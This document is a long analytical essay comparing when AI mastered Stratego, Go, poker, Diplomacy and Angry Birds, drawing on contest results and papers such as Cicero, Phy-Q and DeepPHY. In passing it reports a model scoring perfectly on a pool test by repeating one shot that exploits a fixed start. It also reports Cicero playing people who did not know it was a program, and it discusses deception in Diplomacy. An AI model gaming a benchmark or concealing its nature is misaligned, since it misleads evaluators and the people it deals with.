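The limit on changes also matters in training, because a program that always moves quickly towards whatever beats its current strategy can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. Ataraxos starts with large changes and a strong pull towards random play, and reduces both as it improves.

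Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, more than any other active player. It won 15, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in about one of every 3,900 matches. This estimate treats the games as independent, which is not quite right because Niemeijer could study his opponent between games. Ataraxos did not adapt to him, so if anything this should have helped him. The match took place before August 2025, but many people heard of it only through news reports such as Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

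The result partly supports the structural view. The four properties alone would have given a forecaster no reason to expect AI to take so long to master Stratego, but counting the hidden arrangements as well would have. Researchers' choice of problems explains the delay much less well, since a leading lab had worked hard on the game.

But Stratego's structure didn't determine when AI would master it. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train and learned from 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash had used. Mastering Stratego took a better method, and nobody can predict from a game's rules when someone will find one.

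### Which properties people could have listed beforehand

The structural view is easy to state once we know which games AI has mastered. After AlphaZero mastered Go, one could point out that Go has an exact simulator and a clear score. But specialists had also used Go's structure to explain why AI would master it late. The game has too many legal moves for a deep search, and programs could not tell from a position who was winning. In 2001 specialists thought a world-class Go program would take many decades.

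The methods for playing Go changed between 2001 and 2016, while its rules stayed the same. In their 2017 paper on AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues argue that Go suits their kind of neural network better than chess does, because the same rules apply everywhere on a Go board and a position keeps its meaning when rotated. In chess, a pawn moves in only one direction and has special moves on certain rows. A game's structure can therefore look hard for one method and easy for another.

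To be fair to the view, we can ask what a forecaster could have known before the event:

- **The four properties.** Three of them follow from the rules, so people could have listed them at any time. The value of self-play was clear by the late 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had reached the level of the best backgammon players after about 1.5 million games against itself. But chess, Go, poker and Stratego all have these properties, so the list doesn't put them in any order.
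- **Size.** In 1990 specialists predicted how strong programs would be in 2000. Hsu (2018), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, reproduces the list, which put checkers programs above the best human, chess programs level with the world champion and Go programs at amateur strength. All three predictions were about right, and so was the order. It is also the order that most people would have guessed from how hard the games feel, so it doesn't favour the structural view over the plain one.
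- **Hidden information.** Koller and Pfeffer named this obstacle in 1995. A forecaster who took it to mean that poker would fall after Go would have been right about no-limit hold'em, by about a year, but wrong about the limit version, where Polaris beat professionals eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Limit hold'em is a far smaller game, and its size seems to have mattered more than its hidden cards.
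- **The amount of hidden information.** Anyone could have counted the arrangements in Stratego. The count became useful only when the successful poker methods turned out to depend on it, and by then poker had already fallen.

Specialists had been making such lists more carefully, but about solving games rather than beating people at them. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) asked which characteristics of a two-player game with perfect information decide whether anyone can solve it. They concluded that the number of possible positions matters less than what they called decision complexity, roughly how many lines of play a program has to check to prove the result. They made this structural claim in advance.

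Researchers can also test the view by checking whether a method that works on one game works on others with the same structure. AlphaZero's method worked on both chess and shogi. Sokota and colleagues applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to a shorter form of Stratego and to two card games: Hanabi, where everyone cooperates, and *dou dizhu*, where two players team up against a third. The resulting programs beat top human players at the shorter Stratego and outperformed the best existing programs at both card games. Researchers are less likely to publish failures, so the published record probably overstates how well methods transfer between games.

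Sokota and colleagues also expect the approach to work next on strategic problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. A forecaster can check whether a game meets that condition before anyone has written a program to play it. Angry Birds fails it for programs that see only the screen, and games that fail it need either a different method or a way to learn the missing physics.

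## Diplomacy: does it belong ahead of Angry Birds?

A computer can simulate the Diplomacy board exactly, working out the result of any set of orders. But it can't simulate the other six players, and a player needs some of them as allies. Carter (2026), in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, describes a six-hour game in a café and says most people know Diplomacy as an ordeal that ends friendships.

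Two of the four views therefore give reasons to expect AI to master Diplomacy late. Moravec put social interaction among the skills hardest for machines, and on the structural view, self-play is unreliable when players have to cooperate. Yet Meta's program Cicero was already doing well against people in 2022, when no program had publicly beaten the best Angry Birds players.

### How a self-taught program can learn the wrong habits

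Suppose two allies each have an army next to two enemy provinces, East and West. To capture either province, one ally has to attack it while the other supports that attack. They can't talk and must write their orders at the same time.

| | Ally attacks East | Ally attacks West |
|---|---|---|
| **You support an attack on East** | 1 point each | 0 |
| **You support an attack on West** | 0 | 1 point each |

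A program that plays both allies starts by choosing at random. If West happens to work slightly more often in the first few games, training makes both copies more likely to choose West, so it works even more often. Soon both copies always choose West and succeed. But if human players choose East by habit, the program will fail every time it has a human ally. More self-play can't correct this, because copies of the program never choose East.

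In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, an opponent's habits can't hurt a program that plays all three options equally often. Diplomacy is zero-sum in that the players divide a fixed total score, but two of the seven players can gain together at the expense of a third.

Language is an extreme case of such a habit. A program that learned to send messages only by playing with copies of itself would almost certainly not use English, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

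### Diplomacy without messages

In no-press Diplomacy, players can't send messages and have to cooperate through their orders alone. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA to play it without using any human games as training data.

The number of possible moves was itself a problem. A player can have up to 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, which allows about 10²⁴ combinations in one turn. DORA used a neural network to shortlist combinations for each player, then chose among them using regret matching. It also tried small changes to its best orders in one part of the map and added any that improved the result to the list.

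DORA became superhuman at a two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules. In the seven-player game, the researchers tested it with programs that had learned from human games:

- When one of these programs played against six copies of DORA, it did extremely badly.
- When one copy of DORA played against six of these programs, DORA did badly.

The results suggest that each kind of program had learned habits that didn't work with the other kind. If DORA had just been weak, the other programs should have done well against it, and they didn't. This is good evidence for the structural view, because the two-player version keeps the huge number of moves but removes the need for allies.

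Meta's next program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but its training penalised it for moving too far from human play. Diplodocus and Cicero both used versions of a method called piKL, which predicts how likely a player is to choose each move:

probability of move a ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a model trained on human games gives to the move, and Q(a) is the move's estimated value. The number λ sets how much weight human habits get. Suppose that people choose East 90% of the time, but the program estimates that West is worth 0.1 more. The formula then gives these predictions:

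| λ | Probability of West |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

The larger λ is, the more weight the program gives to people's habits, rather than to what scores best, when it predicts their moves. Diplodocus drew λ from a range of values when it predicted other players' moves, because some people stick to their habits more than others. It used a low λ to choose its own moves.

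Meta tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and all players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third on Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

### How Cicero planned and talked

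Cicero played the full game, with private messages. Bakhtin and colleagues started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters and trained it on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 online games. A model that only imitated those messages would have played no better than the people who wrote them, and it might have promised moves that made no sense. Cicero therefore planned its moves separately and used the language model to talk about them:

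1. It predicted what each player would do, using piKL with a model of human play that took account of the board and the conversation so far.
2. It chose the orders that did best against those predictions, with a slight preference for moves a person might make.
3. It gave the language model an "intent", meaning the orders it planned for itself and the orders it hoped the other player would choose. The language model then wrote a message to fit.
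4. It filtered out bad messages and sent the rest. It then repeated the process whenever it sent or received a message.

In one example, Cicero is playing France and has offered to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and it pulls back its fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that France also leaves two provinces, Cicero moves its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

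Cicero judged whether players would keep their promises by comparing what people usually do after making a similar promise with what the player would gain by breaking theirs, and it had no separate component for detecting lies.

To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers had to label each old message with the orders it referred to. The orders players actually gave weren't reliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. So the researchers trained another model on conversations where the players seemed honest and used it to infer the orders from the messages. In a small test, its labels matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

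Expert players then rated messages written for 126 game situations. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan and 37% high quality, compared with 76% and 21% for a language model without access to the intent or the board.

Sixteen classifiers filtered out nonsense, catching 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that didn't fit the intent. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and blocked those that would hurt Cicero, such as one telling a player that Cicero was about to attack. This third filter was only moderately reliable: experts preferred the messages it accepted over those it rejected only 62% of the time.

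Cicero also learned from self-play, but without conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. The researchers relied instead on the orders in human games, which already reflected how people coordinate after talking.

### How Cicero did against people

Meta entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022. The league gave players five minutes to negotiate each turn, so a game took less than two hours. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and, according to Meta, sent an average of 130 messages a game.

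Games ended after a fixed number of turns, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. If three players finished with 17, 10 and 7 centres, they would score 66%, 23% and 11%.

| Measure | Cicero's result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents |
| Rank among people who played more than one game | Top 10% |
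| Rank among the 19 participants with five or more games | Second |
| Rank in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants | First |

The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so a player of average strength would score 14.3%. Cicero scored 1.8 times that. Meta emphasised that Cicero scored more than twice as much as its opponents, but that ratio is higher because a high score for Cicero lowers the average for everyone else.

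This is clear evidence that Cicero was better than a typical league player, but much weaker evidence that it was better than the best players. Some of the 19 regulars may have played as few as five games, so luck could easily have changed the order at the top. The tournament ranked people by the average of their best three games, which rewards a few very good results.

Cicero's opponents also didn't know they were playing against a program. Bakhtin and colleagues expected that players who knew would try to find it and treat it differently. In their earlier tests without messages, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had predicted progress at Diplomacy, told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that not telling the players was "kind of cheating". He recalled that people who knew might have been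 able to talk Cicero into giving up its resources.

Lee Sedol knew he was playing against a program, so in that respect AlphaGo passed a harder test. But a Go player can't persuade five other people to attack the program. A fair test in Diplomacy might involve telling players that programs sometimes take part, without saying in which games.

### How much of Cicero's success came from talking

Cicero's success seems to show that a program had learned the social skills Moravec expected to be hard for machines. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* with two dozen more games between Cicero and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human playing time. They also converted the messages into a formal representation of their meaning to separate talk about moves from other conversation.

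Cicero consistently outplayed its human opponents, but it was poor at deceiving and persuading them. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that it won through strategy. Diplodocus's results support that conclusion, since it did very well at Diplomacy without talking at all.

Lying may matter less in Diplomacy than the game's reputation suggests. Carter reports that some top players say the best can win without lying, and Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero to be largely honest. But persuasion should matter more when players have more time to talk. Cicero modeled only how a message would affect the current turn and did not plan how to build trust over a whole game. The researchers thought the five-minute limit had helped hide its mistakes, and that slower games would be harder.

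Cicero is weak evidence on whether Moravec was wrong about social skills. It had to write messages that people would accept from another player, which would have seemed a hard social task in 1998. But it reached the top 10% mainly by planning moves well, which is the part of the game machines should master early if Moravec was right.

### What people had forecast

Researchers had worked on Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, mostly writing the rules by hand. The first program to use modern neural networks appeared in 2019, only three years before Cicero. In 2021 the developers of DORA wrote that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play, a claim about methods that came with no date. Cicero and Diplodocus both needed human games, which fits the claim but doesn't prove it.

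In *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the future that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, AI reaches the level of human experts at Diplomacy in 2025. He imagined a system built around a huge language model and trained further against large numbers of people. Cicero combined a language model with game-playing methods, but its language model was small. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counts the date as one of his misses, because AI first beat humans at Diplomacy in late 2022. Kokotajlo later agreed that it had happened faster than he expected, though with less general methods.

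The prediction site Metaculus asked about a higher standard in *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022), which opened four months before Cicero's results came out. In August 2025, almost three years after those results, the question was still open and the median forecast was 26 November 2026. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2025 to September 2028. So these forecasters did not think Cicero had already reached a superhuman level.

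None of these forecasts compares Diplomacy with Angry Birds. The closest is Kokotajlo's story, in which AI assistants that can play video games with people arrive in 2026, a year after AI masters Diplomacy. But he didn't name the games or say how well the assistants would play.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2024 for AI beating the best Angry Birds players, one year before Kokotajlo's date for Diplomacy. That gap is too small to mean much, because the forecasts came from different people at different times and used different standards of human performance. So they don't show that anyone predicted the wrong order for the two games.

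### Diplomacy since Cicero

Later research has mostly moved from specialised programs to general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any large language model play the full game, including the messages, and finds that larger models do best. This ranks the models but doesn't show how they would do against good human players. The paper still describes Cicero as the most notable AI system for Diplomacy.

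*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose orders and tests it against Cicero, with one program playing against six copies of the other. These games have no messages, so they test only strategy. They also can't show how a program would do against six people with different habits.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* criticizes much of this work for looking at who wins and neglecting the negotiations. It uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages and examines how they relate to success. This method could help show whether newer models are more persuasive than Cicero, but it doesn't test them against top players.

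In April 2026, a small prediction market, *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, gave a 56% chance that such models would do this over 40 online games of Diplomacy by 2028. Cicero passed a higher bar, but these models can't have special training for the game.

None of this work shows a program beating the best human players with messages allowed, but that may be because nobody has arranged the match. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, and a team that combined a recent one with Cicero's planning might well succeed. The test would need many games and a group of leading players willing to spend several hours on each game, whereas AlphaGo's match needed one opponent for five games.

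### The same human bar for both games

Cicero placed in the top 10% of Diplomacy players, which is a lower standard than beating the best Angry Birds players. The table uses the same standard for both games, based on full Diplomacy with messages and the results of the Angry Birds contests up to 2017.

| Human bar | Angry Birds | Diplomacy | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than a typical entrant | 2014, on the levels of that time | 2022 | Angry Birds |
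| In the top eighth of entrants | 2015, on the levels of that time | 2022 | Angry Birds |
| Better than every entrant at one event | Not by 2017 | 2022, in one small tournament | Diplomacy, unless an Angry Birds program did it between 2018 and 2022 |
| Better than the best players in the world | Not by early 2023 | Not shown | Unknown |

If the bar is matching a typical player, the order is reversed, and programs reached it in Angry Birds eight years before Diplomacy. But this depends on the levels, because programs fell well behind the typical player again on the harder levels of 2017. If programs in 2022 still couldn't match a typical player on levels like those, Diplomacy came first at this bar too.

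The top eighth of visitors to an AI conference may also have been easier to reach than the top eighth of a Diplomacy league, whose members probably know the game well. This makes Cicero's result more impressive, but it doesn't change which game's programs reached that rank first.

If mastering a game means beating its best players, the claim that AI mastered Diplomacy before Angry Birds is best supported for Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus finished ahead of every person in a tournament that included experts, when no program had publicly beaten the best Angry Birds players. But the tournament didn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best Diplomacy players in the world, and removing messages takes out the part of the game that made AI's early success seem surprising.

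## Is Angry Birds hard for machines, or did few people try?

By early 2023, seven years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, no program had publicly beaten the best Angry Birds players. The game may be hard for machines, or perhaps nobody with the money and computers of a large AI lab tried to master it. Both could be true, so it helps to look at what the programs got wrong and how much work went into them.

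### How one program chose a shot

IHSEV, a program from an engineering school in Brest, France, came second in the 2017 AIBIRDS contest. From the description that Stephenson and colleagues give, it chose a shot roughly like this:

1. The program received a screenshot, 840 pixels wide and 480 high.
2. A vision module turned the picture into a list of birds, pigs and blocks, with the size, material and position of each.
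3. IHSEV used the list to rebuild the level in a physics simulator called Box2D.
4. In the simulator, it fired the current bird at many different angles. If the bird had a special ability, IHSEV also tried triggering it at different moments.
5. It chose the shot that destroyed the most simulated pigs and fired it in the real game.

Hitting an unprotected pig is the easy part. A bird that lands at the height it started from travels R × sin(2 × launch angle), where R is the farthest the slingshot can throw. If R is 600 pixels and the pig is 300 pixels away, the sine must be 0.5, so the bird will hit the pig if it leaves at 15 or 75 degrees. The organisers gave every team a simple program that could already do this calculation. It picked a pig and either the low or high path at random, then fired.

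The hard part is predicting what happens after the bird hits something.

### Where the simulation goes wrong

The screenshot doesn't show how heavy or slippery a block is, so IHSEV had to simulate the level with guessed values. Suppose the real friction between a block and its platform is 0.4, but the program uses 0.5. The distance a block slides is inversely proportional to friction, so a block that really slides 10 pixels will slide only 8 in the simulator. If the edge of the platform is 9 pixels away, the real block falls off while the simulated one stays on, and from then on the simulated level has little in common with the real one.

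Errors also grow as a tower collapses, because each collision depends on the one before. If every collision doubled the error, a block that started one pixel out of place would be 32 pixels out after five collisions.

The range of possible shots is a different problem. Even if a program tests only 180 angles and ten moments for triggering the bird's ability, it has 1,800 choices for one bird and about 5.8 billion sequences for three. Go has far more possible sequences, but a Go program can work out the result of each move exactly and almost instantly, while an Angry Birds program has to simulate a collapse for every shot it considers.

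That takes time, and the contest allowed only 30 minutes for eight levels. Programs could replay a level as often as they liked within the limit, so a fast program got more attempts. Stephenson and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2016 entries in which programs that took longer over each shot tended to score lower.

IHSEV also did not take its remaining birds into account, which made it worse on levels where the best first shot doesn't destroy a pig. On one level in the 2017 quarter-finals, a player had to knock away wooden supports first, so that heavy stone blocks fell and left the pig exposed for the second bird. People saw this easily, but none of the programs solved the level, and most kept firing at pigs or TNT boxes.

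People can't predict a collapse exactly either. They seem to choose shots that will probably work even if the blocks fall a little differently than expected. A program could do something similar by simulating each shot several times with different guesses about friction and weight, then choosing the shot that works most often. IHSEV's developers had proposed a related improvement, correcting the simulator whenever a real shot differed from the simulated one, but they had not built it by the 2017 contest.

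### Rules written by people, and learning from few levels

Six of the ten programs in 2017 chose their shots from a list of strategies that their developers had written, such as hitting the bottom of a tower or rolling a round block onto a pig. Eagle's Wing, the winner, had five strategies and chose among them using a machine learning model trained on a small set of practice levels. Programs of this kind were fast, but they struggled with levels that didn't fit any of their strategies.

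AngryBNU, from Beijing Normal University, used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. It learned from the original game's levels, which every team could practise on. The organisers tested all the programs on 42 of these levels as well as on the new ones:

| Program | How it chose shots | Place in 2017 | Score on 42 known levels | Score in the match against people |
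|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle's Wing | Written strategies | 1st | 1,838,470 | 43,830 |
| IHSEV | Simulation | 2nd | 1,429,280 | 71,020 |
| Angry-HEX | Written rules and simulation | 3rd | 1,534,160 | 22,920 |
| PlanA+ | Written strategies | 4th | 1,576,200 | 73,540 |
| Datalab | Written strategies | 7th | 2,007,850 | Did not qualify |
| AngryBNU | Deep learning | 10th | 1,382,540 | Did not qualify |
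| Organisers' simple program | Random pig | Did not enter | 1,439,660 | Did not play |

AngryBNU scored about as well as the simple program on the known levels but zero on the new ones. Stephenson and colleagues think it had learned the practice levels too closely to cope with any others. That is plausible, since it practised on only 42 levels, while AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go. But a software fault could also explain a score of zero on 16 levels in a row.

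The simple program, which takes random shots at pigs, beat six of the ten entrants on the known levels, including IHSEV. If a team's program can't outscore random shots, its failure against people is better evidence of that program's weakness than of the limits of machines.

### The match against people in 2017

In a match on four new levels, 44 of 45 people beat all four semi-finalist programs. PlanA+ scored highest of the programs with 73,540 points, although it had come last of the four in the main contest. The best human player, Sebastian Rudolph, scored 178,290. TU Dresden reported his win in *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* (2017).

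PlanA+ cleared three of the four levels and averaged about 24,500 points per cleared level. Rudolph must have averaged at least 44,600. The game gives points for unused birds and for damage, so his higher average means he cleared levels more efficiently, as well as clearing more of them.

The match shows that the programs of 2017 were much worse than the people who happened to play. It is weaker evidence about the survey's milestone, which was beating the best players. Rudolph was the best of 45 people at an AI conference, and dedicated Angry Birds players may be much better.

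### Later contests

People had beaten the machines since the first contest, held in Sydney in 2012, for which sixteen entrants had five weeks to prepare. The organiser, Jochen Renz, told The Leader (*In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine*) that chess is clearly defined but that in Angry Birds "you have no idea what will happen".

There are fewer records after 2017. Eagle's Wing won again in 2018, beating the student-written program BamBirds in the final. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* (2018) said the team's next task, playing the best human, would be even tougher. In July 2019, *AI meets Angry Birds* (Renz, Ge and colleagues, 2019) asked whether AI might overtake people that year. IJCAI (2019), the large AI conference that usually hosts the contest, scheduled another match between people and programs for that August. BamBirds won the 2019 contest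 among programs.

In June 2021 several of the organisers wrote in *Hi-Phy* that no program had ever outperformed people, and that a match after every contest had confirmed this (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021). They gave no scores, so the last human win with known scores is the one in 2017, but their statement implies that people won in 2019 too.

*Angry AI Birds*, a blog post from December 2022, repeats the organisers' view that the best programs play reasonably well but don't come close to good human players. No deep learning program had reached a semi-final. The organisers may have written this some time before the post. By then they had also added "deceptive" levels, where the most obvious shot is a mistake, and a separate contest with objects the programs had never seen. Like the harder levels of 2017, these changes make it hard to tell how much the programs improved.

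IJCAI's *Competitions* (2026) lists 14 contests, including ones for mahjong and swinging up a double pendulum, but none for Angry Birds. The Angry Birds contest may have moved or ended. If it has ended, a program could now be able to beat the best players without anyone having arranged a match.

### Testing one physical skill at a time

A contest level usually requires several skills at once, so a failed level doesn't show which skill the program lacked. *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) describes a test the organisers therefore built to test these skills separately. It has 15 scenarios, such as rolling, falling, bouncing, clearing a path and finding the weak point of a structure. The scenarios contain 75 templates, each with 100 levels that differ in where the objects are. All the levels in a scenario can be solved with the same physical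 idea.

Twenty volunteers, none of them experienced at Angry Birds, each tried about two levels from every scenario. A line on the screen showed where the bird would fly, so they didn't need precise aim. They solved almost all the levels within five attempts. On average they needed 1.86 attempts per level and thought for 24 seconds.

Xue and colleagues compared the volunteers with four programs that followed written strategies and four that used deep reinforcement learning. They tested the learning programs in two ways:

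| | New levels from familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning programs given a list of objects | About 33% solved | 12% and 14% |
| Learning programs given a picture | About 24% | 9% and 10% |
| Three past contest winners, with written strategies | 14% to 15% | Almost double the learning programs' rate |

The learning programs did better on new levels that resembled the ones they had practised on than on levels where they had to apply the same idea in a new setting. This fits what happened to AngryBNU. The programs with written strategies did well when a strategy matched the scenario. For example, Datalab and Eagle's Wing both had a rule about round blocks, and they did best at rolling.

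The test's overall score, called Phy-Q, leaves out the two scenarios that a player can solve by firing straight at the pig. For each of the other 13, it subtracts the average human pass rate from the program's pass rate and divides the result by the standard deviation of the human pass rates, a measure of how much people differ. The average of these 13 numbers is Z, and the score is:

Phy-Q = 100 + 13.58 × Z

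The scale gives an average person 100 and a program that fires at random 0, so one standard deviation is 13.58 points. BamBirds, the best program, scored 14, which means it was on average 6.3 standard deviations below the human mean. Eagle's Wing scored 12, Datalab 7, and a program that always fires at a pig -2.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A person who solved a level on the first attempt scored 100%, and each extra attempt lowered the score by 20 points, down to 20% for solving it on the fifth. For the programs with written strategies, the score was the share of five separate attempts that succeeded. A player who succeeds half the time would average 50% under the programs' rule but 81% under the human one.

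But the difference in scoring doesn't explain most of the gap. Eagle's Wing passed 11% of its attempts in the 13 scenarios. Under the rule used for the volunteers, it would have scored at most about 29%, while their 1.86 attempts per level correspond to roughly 80%.

Xue and colleagues also ran the older programs on levels from the 2021 contest. BamBirds passed 27% of the time, Eagle's Wing and Datalab 20%, and the program that always fires at a pig never passed. The order matched their Phy-Q scores, so Phy-Q seems to measure skills that matter in the contest.

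The volunteers' results are good evidence for Moravec's view of perception and movement. Adults with little experience of the game used what they had learned elsewhere about rolling and falling, while programs that had practised on many levels still couldn't apply such knowledge to new templates.

### General AI models on Angry Birds

Since then, general models have become able to look at a screenshot and suggest a shot without special training. In August 2025, *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues) tested 17 of them on 34 levels from the first chapter of the original game. Each model received a screenshot and a list of its birds, and replied with an angle from 0 to 90 degrees and a power from 0 to 1. It saw the result of each shot before choosing the next. It didn't have to decide when to trigger a bird's ability.

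| Player | Levels cleared | Share of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 22 | 64.71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model | 14 | 41.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 12 each | 35.29% |
| Random shots | 6 | 17.65% |

The human players were two of the paper's authors, neither of them an expert, and on average they failed 12 of the levels. The claim that people find Angry Birds easy therefore needs qualifying. The game is easy to learn, but clearing a level with a fixed number of birds is harder. Someone playing for fun can try again after failing.

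The best model was eight levels behind them, a much smaller gap than the one between people and programs in Phy-Q. But the human bar was low, so the result doesn't show how far the models were from the best players. With only 34 levels, a difference of two or three between models could easily be luck.

The game awards up to three stars for clearing a level with few birds and a lot of damage, and several models averaged slightly more stars per cleared level than the people did. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models could aim well enough but couldn't reliably predict how a structure would collapse, or how one bird's damage would change the next shot. The 2017 programs had the same weaknesses, although the general models worked in a completely different way.

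*DeepPHY* also includes other physics puzzles, which help to show whether the difficulty is peculiar to Angry Birds:

- In Cut the Rope, the player cuts ropes at the right moment to swing a piece of candy into a monster's mouth. People cleared 41% of the levels, the best model 26% and random play 11%.
- In PHYRE, the player places one ball so that it sets off a chain of events. The models had just 125 options, made up of 25 positions and five sizes, and ten attempts. Even so, the best success rate was only about 23%.
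- In I-PHYRE, the player removes blocks in the right order and at the right times. OpenAI's o3 solved 82% within ten attempts.

Some physics puzzles are therefore harder than others for the same models. PHYRE also shows that reducing a continuous range of actions to a short list doesn't make a puzzle easy.

Success rates can mislead, as a simulated game of pool in the same test shows. GPT-4o-mini won all 100 of its games, apparently matching the human score, but it played the same shot every time, at medium speed with top spin. The game always started in the same position, so the shot always worked on the eighth attempt.

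All these results are from models released by mid-2025. On ARC Prize's video games, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months of 2026, so the *DeepPHY* scores may be badly out of date. There seems to be no published Angry Birds score for the leading models of 2026. Researchers are still writing similar tests, such as *DominoBench* (2026), which tests whether models can reason through several physical steps from a still picture. This continued work suggests that physical reasoning is not solved, but it doesn't show how a current model would do at Angry Birds.

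### The case that few people tried

The people who worked on Angry Birds had few resources. The ten programs entered in 2017 came mostly from universities, and some were student projects. The organisers increased the memory in each computer from 4 to 8 gigabytes, about as much as a cheap laptop has, because AngryBNU's deep learning needed it. Xue and colleagues rented four computers for the learning programs in the Phy-Q test. By comparison, training AlphaZero took about 5,000 specialised chips.

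No large lab seems to have tried to build a champion Angry Birds program the way DeepMind did for Go and StarCraft. The *DeepPHY* team was mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it tested existing models rather than training one to play.

The game's owner, Rovio, has the code and the levels. But according to Rovio's *Machine Learning Meets Puzzle Game Design*, the company trains programs to play a different puzzle game, *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, so that it can predict how people will do on new levels. A program that played better than everyone would not help with those predictions.

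Researchers outside Rovio can't get the original code, so they can't easily speed the game up, run thousands of copies or read off the weight of a block. *From Unstable to Playable* (2025) explains that most of them use a clone called Science Birds. Much of the work with Science Birds is about designing levels, which became a contest of its own in 2016. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes another Science Birds contest, in which language models arrange blocks into stable structures shaped like letters.

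A well-funded lab could probably get around several of the obstacles that stopped IHSEV. The game's physics is the same on every level, so a team could fire thousands of shots, measure how each kind of block behaves and correct its simulator. Level generators could supply enough practice levels to train a neural network.

A lab could also train a program on a fast copy of the game, such as the Phy-Q software, which runs up to 50 times faster than normal play. At that top speed, if a collapse normally takes ten seconds, the program could try 180 angles in 36 seconds on one computer. Trying every pair of angles for two birds would take about 1.8 hours, or about a minute on 100 computers. The program couldn't use this copy during a contest, but it could learn beforehand from the best shots it found, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own searches.

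The 2016 survey asked what a leading lab could do if it chose to, so the contest results leave its forecast unresolved.

### Why neglect is not the whole explanation

Small teams have done very well at other games. The University of Alberta's poker group needed about ten years to beat professionals at limit hold'em, and the Stratego program Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train. People also entered programs in Angry Birds competitions for about ten years, but none of the programs played nearly as well as the best players. So a lack of money can't be the only reason they did worse.

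The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Alberta group was a permanent team of specialists who could simulate poker exactly. But the simulator is part of the answer, because a small team can do a lot with an exact one, and a game without one needs more work before the same methods become useful.

The contest was also easy to enter. The organisers supplied a working program, including the vision module and the aiming calculation, and published the code of earlier entrants. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency helped to pay for Phy-Q. By 2021, researchers had a fast copy of the game and 7,500 levels, which makes a shortage of levels a weaker explanation for the poor results. The learning programs tested in Phy-Q still failed on most new templates.

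The general models of 2025 played much worse than two ordinary people, but they had no practice at the game. The companies behind them had plenty of money but weren't trying to win at Angry Birds. The contest teams worked specifically on the game, with few resources. Nobody is known to have put large resources into building a system to play it.

The people who knew the contest best didn't expect a quick win. Stephenson and colleagues call the survey's forecast that programs would outperform people within about three years "a severe underestimation" of the challenge. They were right that no program would win the contest by then, but they were judging from the programs they had seen rather than estimating what a top lab could do.

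Angry Birds does seem hard for machines, specifically in predicting collapses and setting up later shots. Programs of very different kinds failed at both, and spending more on the same methods might not have helped much. But there is no good evidence that a serious effort would have failed. Angry Birds probably needed more preparation than Go and offered much less prestige, which would explain why the large labs left it alone.

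The organisers' choice of levels makes it harder to judge whether Angry Birds is hard for machines. They recommended, in their report on the 2017 contest, designing levels that are hard for programs but easy for people. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it also produces the selection effect that Narayanan describes.

### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

The most direct test would be to give a strong team a year, a fast copy of the game and a large budget, then have its program play the best human players on levels that neither has seen. A win would show that earlier programs had lacked effort or good methods, but a loss would be harder to interpret because another team might have had a better idea.

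A more informative version would vary one thing at a time:

| What to vary | If neglect is the main reason | If the game itself is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The computing budget, from a student project's to a large lab's | Scores rise steadily towards the best players' | Scores level off well below them |
| Whether the program has the exact physics | It makes little difference once the budget is large | Programs with the exact physics do far better at every budget |
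| Whether a level needs one shot or several | The gap closes for both kinds | The gap stays for levels that need several |

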